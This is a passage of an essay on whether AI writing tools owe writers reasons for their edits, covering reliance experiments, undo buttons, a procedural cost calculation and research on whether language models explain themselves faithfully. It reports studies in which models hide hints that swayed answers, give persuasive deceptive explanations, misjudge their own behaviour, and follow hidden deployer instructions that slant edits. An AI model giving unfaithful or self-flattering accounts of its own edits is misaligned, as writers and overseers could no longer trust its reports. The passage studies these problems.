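A duty to explain can exist without authority over the writer, as it does for copyeditors. By professional convention, they correct spelling and apply the publisher's style without discussing each change, but they ask the author before altering the meaning. A copyeditor who doubted the sentence about liver damage might write in the margin, "The study you cite found only a correlation. Change 'causes' to 'may cause'?"

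The copyeditor's query identifies the proposed change, gives a reason the author can check, and leaves the decision to the author. It doesn't describe how the copyeditor noticed the problem, because the author doesn't need to know that to answer. The publisher may have power over the author, since it can refuse to print the book, but the copyeditor would owe the query even to an author who was paying for the work and could ignore every suggestion.

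A duty based on service therefore requires the company to tell the writer what the writer would want to know before sending the text, including whether an edit may have changed the meaning, whether a detail is invented, and whether anyone else's aims shaped the result. Unlike a duty based on power, it doesn't require the company to show that it had a right to make the rules. The writer can also waive it, as the Restatement lets a principal decline to hear certain facts. A novelist in a hurry could tell the tool to fix everything without asking questions, but no single user could waive an explanation that a company owed to the public.

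Explaining an edit doesn't make up for disobeying the writer. If the merger site had attached a note disclosing that its instructions fixed the conclusion, it would still have written the wrong letter. The note would be useful mainly because Antell would then know not to send the letter.

The comparison with copyeditors is weak in practice because a copyeditor usually notices when a change might affect the meaning, and so knows when to ask. A model that fails to detect sarcasm in a post is unlikely to flag the edit that removes it. A tool could ask about every change that might matter, but a writer who received forty questions about a two-page letter would probably stop reading them.

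### When small edits add up

Suppose one company's tool edits ten million messages a day and makes one in a hundred slightly more favorable to some policy. Each writer loses very little, but 100,000 messages a day now lean a bit further in the same direction. Lazar argues that modest effects can add up to significant power when a few people control them all. One of Lazar's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The chief executive of the company that makes it could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

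Edits add up in this way only if they lean in the same direction and someone can change that direction. The experiments on social media posts suggest that both conditions can hold, since models often lean one way on a topic and a single guideline in X's instructions shifted Grok's explanations. X had this ability whether or not anyone there intended the effect.

Competition could limit this power. Vredenburgh observes that if a government required banks to use several different credit-scoring models, a personalized explanation of any one set of criteria would matter less. Editing tools with different biases could likewise offset each other. But most of the models in those experiments were biased in the same direction on most topics, so writers might switch tools without escaping the bias. In that case, no single company would control the overall effect, and any one company's explanation would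 cover only part of it.

Even when one company controls the effect, its power is mainly over public debate, because each writer can still reject an edit as easily as if nobody else used the tool. The argument from scale therefore supports giving reasons to the public. Lazar says that explanations are more urgent for the system as a whole when the stakes are modest for individuals but high overall. A company could publish the rules its tool follows and the results of tests for political lean, without attaching reasons to individual edits.

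*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a similar proposal for cases where explaining every output is impractical. Companies could publish stable principles for what a system will and won't do, send short letters of reasons when a decision has significant consequences, and let people ask for a review. Abiri's aim is to earn public acceptance, but published principles would also help outsiders judge whether the company deserved it.

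These arguments are easy to overstate. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar warns against equating the power of companies whose algorithms mediate online life with state power. The stakes are lower, even though, as Lazar points out, such companies can shape everything people do through their systems, while a state leaves people free to deal with each other directly within the limits it sets. Lazar's warning applies even more strongly to an optional Rewrite button.

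Small edits can also add up for one person. Someone who runs every work email through the same tool for years may come to seem more confident to colleagues than they feel, and no single email would reveal it. *Reactive Writers* found that good experiences with an assistant made people trust and rely on it more, so regular users may also become less likely to check its edits. A provider that had measured its tool's tendency to make writers sound more confident should tell users, because they would want to know and could hardly discover it alone.

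### Which account fits which alteration

The table applies both accounts to the five kinds of alteration, assuming that the writer is free not to use the tool.

| Alteration | Serious power over the writer? | What good service requires |
|---|---|---|
| Requested correction | Rarely | Correct the errors, and ask before changing the meaning |
| Requested rewrite | Rarely | Point out changes that go beyond the requested style |
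| Draft from notes | Rarely | Follow the writer's stance, mark invented details, and disclose anyone else's aims |
| Silent edit | Sometimes, until the writer finds out | Don't make the edit, and tell the writer promptly if it happens |
| Platform change | Sometimes, because the writer can't prevent it | Depends on whether the platform claims to act for the writer |

The answers in the middle column can change if the writer has to use the tool. A word processor at home has little power over the writer when it makes a requested correction, but a compulsory proofreader that alters an asylum seeker's statement has a lot. The service account still applies in the second case, and the legitimacy argument also requires the authority to justify its rules to the public.

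Platform changes can fall outside both accounts. Meta defended Instagram's headlines as a help to readers, so it could say it was not acting for the people who wrote the posts. A single headline also usually matters too little for the legitimacy argument to apply. Chapman still has a good complaint, but needs a correction from Instagram more than an explanation. An explanation would matter mainly if the error kept coming back.

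## What reasons add to visible changes and an undo button

A welfare claimant needs reasons for a refusal because only an official can reverse it, and the claimant has to persuade that official. A writer who can see an edit can usually reverse it with one click, without persuading anyone. If reasons exist to let people contest decisions and correct errors, a clear change record and an undo button may already serve those purposes. This objection to a duty to explain edits seems right for a moved comma.

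### Contesting without an argument

Research on contestable AI (systems whose decisions people can challenge) is mostly about decisions such as who gets a loan or a job. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". A writer with an undo button can reverse an AI system's edit without making such a demand.

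Undo also lets writers override a tool's rules, which reasons alone do not. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants saw AI as a rigid decision maker that handled mechanical tasks well. They wanted to be able to go beyond formal criteria and work around the system, which the researchers call negotiability. With undo, a writer who likes a sentence fragment can keep it without asking for an exception, whatever the tool's rules are.

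The objection is weaker when the problem lies in the tool rather than in a single edit. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can contest an AI system's output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model. A loan applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason for it, but knowing the reason makes for a better objection. For example, an applicant refused over career breaks could show that an employer had encouraged the breaks for training. But nobody can object to the reasoning, or to a bias in the model, without some explanation of how the system works.

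Undo deals only with the output. Suppose a deployer instructs an AI system to soften every medical claim. A writer could change "may cause" back to "causes" every time and never learn that the instruction exists, let alone ask the company to drop it. An explanation would reveal the instruction, but the company would also need a way to receive complaints about it. People do make such complaints. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reviews disputes in which people challenged the design of AI systems and the practices of the institutions using them, as well as individual outputs.

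### Writers who cannot judge an edit

An undo button helps only writers who can tell which edits to undo. *Towards Explainable AI Writing Assistants for Non-native English Speakers* (2023) interviewed 15 people who often wrote emails in English as a foreign language. Most used Grammarly, and some used tools that offer several paraphrases of a sentence. They could see every suggestion and ignore any of them, but many could not tell which ones were good.

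One participant worried that a boss might read "apply for leave" as a request to quit. Another couldn't tell whether a grammatically correct question to an academic advisor sounded polite or rude. Four were wary of suggestions because they didn't know the reasons for them, and seven said they had given up on getting satisfactory results. More proficient participants had less trouble. One, who wrote about eight English emails a day, found it easy to pick the right suggestion.

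These writers wanted help, but not always a reason. Eight looked for examples of the phrase in dictionaries and other sources they trusted, while four said they valued written explanations. Kim and Kim proposed adding examples and explanations to writing tools, along with usage trends and the model's confidence scores. They did not test whether any of these would improve writers' choices.

Expertise may matter for native speakers too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts for scientific papers. When they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract, they generally saw less need to change the AI-written ones. People with doctorates did the opposite and edited the AI's abstracts substantially more. The result suggests that the ability to reject a change is most useful to people who already know the subject, though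 more editing isn't always better.

### Explanations that people believe too easily

Giving less expert writers a reason for each edit may not help them, because people who can't judge an edit may not be able to judge the reason either.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults to answer difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance so they could vary whether an answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

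| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources helped in both cases, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the low scores in the last column are weak evidence about everyday use, but the direction of the effects is informative.

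Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation had an inconsistency like this. A bad reason can therefore help if it is specific enough for the reader to notice the error.

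*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People avoided 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they agreed with more of the AI's correct answers too, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

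The two results may differ because of what people could check. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Readers can't do this with an explanation of what share of South Americans live in Brazil. If this is right, reasons should help most when the writer can compare them with the text. When a tool deletes "not" and gives grammar as the reason, anyone who rereads the sentence can see that its meaning has reversed. But if the reason is that "liaise" sounds friendlier than "talk", a learner of English can't check it by rereading the sentence.

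Explanations can also make deliberate falsehoods more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,192 people in which researchers had GPT-3 explain why true headlines were false and false ones true. These explanations could convince people more than honest ones did. An editing tool built to serve an advocacy campaign could exploit this.

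*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanation as an argument for the user to evaluate rather than a report of how the model reached its answer. This is good advice for a writer who knows the subject, but it is hard to follow for someone who turned to the tool because they couldn't evaluate the sentence themselves.

### More changes than anyone will read

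A writer may be able to judge an edit and still not look at it. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that highlighted the AI's changes and asked for confirmation before applying them. Participants liked the highlighting, but many admitted they often accepted changes without looking closely.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, measured the problem among students who had each written a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 gave every student eight suggestions, four of which the researchers had deliberately made flawed. One flawed suggestion cited invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

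The students who gave no reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and 31% of these students accepted all eight suggestions. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and slightly more of the sound ones, though the difference for sound suggestions could easily be due to chance.

In this experiment the students, not the tool, had to give the reasons. Some gave thin ones, such as "worth adding", and some repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. The requirement still had a large effect, perhaps because it made clicking through the list harder. But among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions rose from about two minutes to almost five, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. A student might reasonably spend that long on coursework, but few people would do so for every edit to an email.

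Giving reasons may also encourage users to scrutinize changes. *Semantic Commit* (2025) tested a tool that finds conflicts in a document and explains each change it proposes. Participants thought more critically about the edits, and one said they would have ignored parts of the document if working alone. They compared the tool with OpenAI's Canvas, which applied changes automatically, and eight of them had doubts about using Canvas. But the two tools differed in several ways, so the reasons may not be the only cause of the extra scrutiny.

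### Rewrites that make the change record unreadable

When a tool rewrites a whole page, the change record can be one long deletion followed by one long insertion. The writer has to compare the two versions in full, which a change record is supposed to make unnecessary. A reason for the whole rewrite, such as "made the letter more persuasive", would hardly help.

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals, 17% of whom said they copied an AI's new version of a document in full. Instead of rewriting the whole document, their experimental editor, InkSync, had GPT-4 propose small edits inside it, with deletions in red and additions in green. InkSync warned the writer when an edit added new information and suggested web searches for checking it. A second person could then audit the document in a view that highlighted everything the AI had contributed.

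To test these features, the researchers secretly instructed the model to make some of its suggestions inaccurate, then had 35 people customize travel agency emails. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with them. With the audit added, somebody prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. Everyone seems to have worked without the warnings first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

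InkSync is an old system, but its results still help the case against a duty to give reasons. These features showed the writer where to look and how to check, without explaining why the model had made an edit. A similar warning could have flagged the invented memory of unemployment in the merger letter as soon as the draft appeared. It might have missed the reversed conclusion, because "drop your opposition" adds hardly any new facts.

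Each check also took an average of 44 seconds, which is reasonable for one doubtful claim about Madagascar but not for each of forty small edits.

### What undo cannot reverse

An undo button can restore a draft, but it can't retrieve a letter from an attorney general's inbox or change what a patient has already read in a leaflet. Once the text has gone out, the writer needs a copy of what people received and a way to correct it. An explanation of what caused the error can help, because telling the recipient that a faulty template added the false sentence is more convincing than just denying having written it. The explanation can also show whether other people's letters contain the same error.

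Platform changes raise the same problem. Abiri proposes a review of AI-backed decisions that would have to be prompt and impartial, and lead to a remedy as well as an explanation.

Undo also can't make a writer forget an idea they have already read. In *Reactive Writers*, topics from the AI's suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays even after accounting for text that writers accepted directly. Attaching a reason to each suggestion probably wouldn't prevent this, since the writer would still have to read the suggestion.

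American law has dealt with a similar question about reversible harm. In 1972, a state agency wrote to a man named Eldridge that it had tentatively decided to end his disability benefits. One reason it gave was that his back no longer severely limited his movements. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back as the agency believed. The agency ended the benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

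Eldridge lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Court considered, among other things, that a claimant who eventually won would receive "full retroactive relief", so only the income in the meantime was at stake. That relief is the closest legal parallel to an undo button. In dissent, Justice William Brennan described harm that back pay would not have undone. Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure and he had lost his furniture, so the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

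The U.S. Supreme Court approved the existing procedure partly because the agency had already given claimants its reasons by letter, so they could respond to the issues it thought crucial. The Court decided only that Eldridge had no right to an oral hearing as well before his payments stopped, so the ruling doesn't show that people can do without reasons.

### Weighing a reason against the time it takes

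*Mathews* is best known for its test of how much procedure the government owes somebody. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The test governs public bodies, not software companies, but it can be adapted to ask whether an editing tool should attach a reason to each edit. The writer's time can stand for both the interest at stake and the cost. The saving is then

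time saved per edit = share of edits that distort the meaning × increase in the share of distortions caught × time lost per missed distortion

In an invented example, 5% of a tool's edits distort the writer's meaning, and each distortion the writer misses takes 30 minutes of apologies and corrections. Writers in this example catch 60% of the distortions with a change record alone, and 75% when a reason appears beside each edit.

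In 1,000 edits there would be 50 distortions. Writers would miss 20 of them if they weren't given reasons and 12.5, on average, if they were. Avoiding 7.5 misses saves 225 minutes, or 13.5 seconds per edit. If each reason takes 10 seconds to read, writers save a net 3.5 seconds per edit.

The result changes with the assumptions, as the table shows. The last row covers the case where the tool gives plausible but wrong reasons for its distorting edits, and these reasons reassure writers who would otherwise have been suspicious.

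| Edits that distort meaning | Distortions caught, without and with reasons | Saving per edit before reading time | Saving after 10 seconds of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% → 75% | 13.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| 0.5% | 60% → 75% | 1.35 seconds | −8.65 seconds |
| 5% | 60% → 50% | −9 seconds | −19 seconds |

If reasons work as well as in the first row, they are worth the time it takes to read them only when more than about 3.7% of edits distort the meaning. A good proofreading tool might distort far fewer, in which case explaining every edit would waste the writer's time. But even at 0.5%, reasons would still be worth reading if each missed distortion lost the writer more than about 3 hours and 42 minutes, as a mistake in a court filing easily could.

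Misleading reasons can cancel the benefit even if they are uncommon. Suppose each distorting edit comes with either a good reason, which raises detection to 75%, or a misleading one, which lowers it to 50%. If 5% of edits are distorting, the average saving is less than the reading time when more than about 16% of the reasons for distorting edits are misleading. The benefit of giving reasons therefore depends heavily on how accurately models explain their own edits.

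The experiments are only a rough check on the invented numbers, because none of them measured how often writers catch distorted meanings with and without the tool's reasons. Explanations increased how often people avoided the AI's errors by 20 percentage points in the LSAT experiment, but reduced it by almost five in the experiment with Theta. If 5% of edits distorted the meaning, explanations would save 18 seconds per edit at the LSAT rate or lose about four at the Theta rate, not counting the time spent reading them.

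A tool could improve the balance by giving reasons only for edits that seem likely to change the meaning. If 20% of those edits did distort it, each reason would save 54 seconds. But the tool would have to pick the right edits. InkSync's model matched a human judge's verdict 97.5% of the time on whether an edit added new information, but a shift in stance is probably harder to detect.

### What the calculation leaves out

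The calculation includes only the writer's time. If the tool wrongly changes "causes liver damage" to "may cause liver damage", the writer might spend half an hour fixing it, but a patient who read the weaker warning could suffer far more. The patient never used the tool and can't undo the edit. Invented testimony in campaign letters can do a different sort of harm, because a public official may mistake it for evidence.

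It also omits some of the benefits of reasons. A good reason can stop a writer from rejecting a useful edit, as Theta's explanations did when its answers were right. Writers can also learn from reasons. One of the non-native speakers Kim and Kim interviewed said Grammarly's explanations made them more careful with similar expressions later.

Averages hide differences between writers. The fluent participant who wrote eight emails a day would lose 10 seconds on each explanation and gain very little, while someone who feared accidentally resigning might gladly read one for a minute. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this limitation in *Mathews*, holding that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Agencies need standard procedures, but software can let each writer choose how much explanation to see.

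Mashaw describes the *Mathews* test as part of a "social welfare calculation", in which a person gets reasons only if they are useful enough to justify the expense. Dignity doesn't fit into that calculation. If an institution owes people reasons out of respect, it can't withhold them because they would save only 1.35 seconds.

This argument is weaker against an editing tool than against a benefits office, because a writer who can reject an edit is not simply subject to someone else's decision. An undo button shows some respect for the writer's judgment by leaving the choice to them, but they have a real choice only if they understand the edit. For example, the participant who couldn't tell a polite question from a rude one could see every option on the screen but was still mostly guessing.

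## How accurately language models explain their own output

A writer who can't judge an edit has to rely on the reason that comes with it. If a language model writes that reason, the reason's value depends partly on whether the model can report what led to the edit.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. For example, if a tool softened a medical claim only because of a hidden instruction, an explanation that attributed the change to weak evidence would be plausible but unfaithful.

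According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, one reason to expect unfaithful explanations is that a model generates an explanation by the same process as an answer and has no separate record of how it reached the answer. When a writer asks why it changed a verb, the model produces a likely reply, which may just be the reason a person would give. The reply can still be true, because the draft and the deployer's instructions are normally still in the text the model is working from, and that text may contain the real cause.

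### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily read a model's reasons from its internal calculations, so they often introduce a known influence on its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The researchers repeat this with many questions and count how often the explanations mention the hint.

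*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned hints in the prompt when explaining their answers. In one version, the prompt included worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

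In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, both more often than the older models.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that a hint influenced the model, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change the output. A careful test therefore repeats each question several times with the hint and several times without it.

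This test has become less useful for new models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models fall for misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer changed answers to explain. They quote Anthropic's statement in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

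Newer models can still misjudge what affects their answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school math problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When the researchers separately asked each model whether the added text would change its answer, both answered no.

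Tests of editing tools shouldn't have the problem of hints losing their effect as models improve. Better models ignore misleading hints, but deployers want models to follow their instructions, so researchers could keep planting instructions in editing tools.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but it may still misrepresent how the model reached that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often used hints in the prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning.

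Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three procedures. Five small open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), judged which of two summaries was better. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by the same language model. The researchers added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program.

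Researchers first swapped the labels on the summaries and asked models for a verdict, then revealed the true labels. Models that gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Models that first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency changed theirs in 76% to 82% of cases. The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when models had to write notes with quotations, which they could not change later, and then score the summaries from the notes alone.

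In one test, considering the four criteria first made the explanations worse. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant words, 48% to 70% of the explanations from this procedure reflected the padding, for instance by treating extra length as useful detail. This compares with 30% to 55% when the model gave a verdict and then explained it, and 15% to 26% with locked notes. A list of criteria may give a model more ways to justify a preference.

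The study is limited because the researchers reported no margins of error, and because models with locked notes declared more ties, which was usually the right verdict on summaries built to be equal. Still, an editing tool could use a similar procedure by quoting the words it flags, and any evidence against them, before rewriting. This would make it harder for the tool to invent a reason after making an edit, although a hidden instruction could still influence which evidence it chose.

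### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues, who make the strongest case for self-explanations, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis is the patient's age, for example, the model should be more likely to give a different diagnosis for a much younger patient.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered two-way questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon quit, and explained its answers. Five other models then had to predict its answer about a person who differed in one or two details. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculated the benefit as

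gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictions are 80% accurate without explanations and 86% accurate with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanations removed.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to about 37%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. The smallest models' explanations were among the least helpful, but size had no clear link to gain among the leading commercial models.

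About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model that wrote them, misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, so the principle can't explain both choices.

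The average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 43% on diabetes questions. An edit to an opinion piece may have more in common with the dilemmas, but the study tested only questions with two possible answers, not edits. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the method to free text as an open problem.

### Explaining an answer by changing the question

A model can also explain its answer by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative and judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model then had to edit the text just enough to change its answer. The researchers gave the edited text back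 to the model as a new question to see whether the answer changed.

The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking the models to identify the important evidence first made their edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked. But those edits changed the models' answers less often, so an explanation can become less accurate even as it looks more human.

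Earlier results varied widely. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reported that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that most of the seven models they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time on math problems. In one case, they asked a Llama model to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Failures like this may be due more to poor arithmetic than to a lack of self-knowledge.

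This kind of explanation is useful for editing because a company can check it. If the explanation for softening a sentence is that it contained the word "liar", the company can remove the word and run the edit again. If the tool still softens the sentence, the word was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. The company should repeat the edit several times, since small changes to the text can affect the result by chance.

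### Knowing itself or knowing AI models

A model might explain its answer correctly because it has learned how AI models usually behave, rather than because it knows how it produced that answer.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations consistently produced larger gains, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. This suggests some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could also provide.

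*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. It tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning. The models had to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of a range of school and university subjects.

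The researchers compared the predictions with the models' measured behavior using correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The table shows the averages.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
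| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about AI in general worked about as well as asking it about itself. Asking it about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, models given only a general description estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. The most advanced models didn't show detectably better self-knowledge, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

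The two studies can both be right, because they used different kinds of question. Mayne and colleagues asked for reasons for a particular answer, which is closer to a user asking "Why did you change this sentence?" Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations, which is closer to "Do you usually soften criticism?" The company should answer that second question by measuring a sample of edits.

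### Reports about internal states

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested whether a model's account of its own state stays the same when only the wording around it changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated how unpleasant their current state was on a scale from 1 to 7.

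The models could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain". The tool did not help with the task, but the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used it. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models. Two of the models still showed the effect when told to ignore such descriptions and rate only their progress.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about edits, because it collected ratings of a state rather than reasons for an answer. Szeider also accepts that the description might have changed some internal state that the ratings accurately tracked. But the result suggests a risk that, if a deployer's instructions call an editing tool a "clarity assistant", the model will be more inclined to give clarity as the reason for any edit it makes.

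In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara altered the internal calculations of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Yet a simple program that read the internal signals of two of the models detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations was correct in all 200 test cases, 100 with an alteration and 100 without.

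The information was therefore present inside the models, but they didn't report it. Likewise, the cause of an edit may have left a trace inside a model even if the model doesn't mention it. Companies with access to a model's internal signals might eventually check them directly, although finding a deliberate alteration is much easier than finding the reason for a changed verb.

### Training models to explain themselves

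If models have usable information about their own behavior, training might teach them to report it. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June, and Zeng and colleagues tested it in August. In October, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that accurate self-reports could emerge without such training.

| Study | Models | Training | What carried over |
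|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-8B | Predicting whether the answer would change without a hint or instruction | Explanations extended to behavior the model learned at the same time, but each model practiced only one type of task |
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B | Answering several kinds of question about the model's own behavior | Training on one kind of question often improved others, but unevenly |
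| Atkinson and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-32B | Making choices for fictional characters, with no practice at explaining them | Reports became accurate for the preferences learned in training, but not in smaller Qwen models trained the usual way |

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so the explanations it learned may go out of date. Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations can still match its current behavior. They trained models on explanations of their original behavior while limiting how far that behavior could drift. When the original and current behavior differed, the models' explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the limit on drift, the explanations no longer matched the current behavior more often than the original.

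Some of the cues in this study were instructions placed before the user's message, as a deployer's instructions often are. For example, an instruction might give the user's occupation, and the model had to predict whether it would still refuse the request without that instruction. This is the closest any of these studies came to asking an editing tool whether a deployer's instructions had caused a change. However, the question identified the instruction, and a writer who doesn't know that an instruction exists can't ask about its effect.

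Zeng and colleagues trained three models to predict their own behavior, and all three improved on new math, coding, safety and fairness questions. They didn't find a consistent advantage for models explaining themselves, and in one comparison Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. This weakens claims about introspection but matters less to writers, who mainly need the explanation to be right.

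In the experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, each fictional character had five randomly chosen preferences about features such as the price and noise of washing machines. The researchers trained the model to choose for the characters and separately asked it how much each feature mattered. Early in training, its choices already matched the intended preferences well, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to give such reports. Models with accurate reports also seemed to use more of the same internal processing for choosing and reporting, which is some evidence that the reports weren't lucky guesses.

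Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practiced, but not at predicting their own behavior in general. Together, the studies suggest that developers can improve models' self-explanations, but would need to train and test the models on explaining edits specifically.

### What this means for edits

None of the studies described here involved a model explaining changes to a person's prose. An edit is also more complicated than a multiple-choice answer, because one rewritten paragraph can contain a dozen changes with different causes.

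A model may explain the effects of instructions fairly well but explain the effects of its own habits poorly. It could quote a deployer's instruction to soften medical claims, but a habit from training, such as Gemma's tendency to make posts about feminism more favorable, doesn't appear anywhere in the text it receives.

Even quoting an instruction accurately may not reveal its effect. For example, a user who read X's guideline about mainstream narratives would not learn which way it biased Grok's explanations of posts about abortion.

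In the hypothetical calculation of how much time reasons save, reasons stopped being worth reading once more than about 16% of those given for distorting edits were misleading. Mayne and colleagues found rates of 6% to 15%, slightly below that threshold, but those are averages over ordinary questions. A distorting edit may be more like an answer changed by a planted hint, and DeepSeek R1 didn't mention the hint in 61% of those cases. Neither figure comes from edits, so they are mainly a reason to measure the rate for edits directly.

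### A test with a hidden instruction

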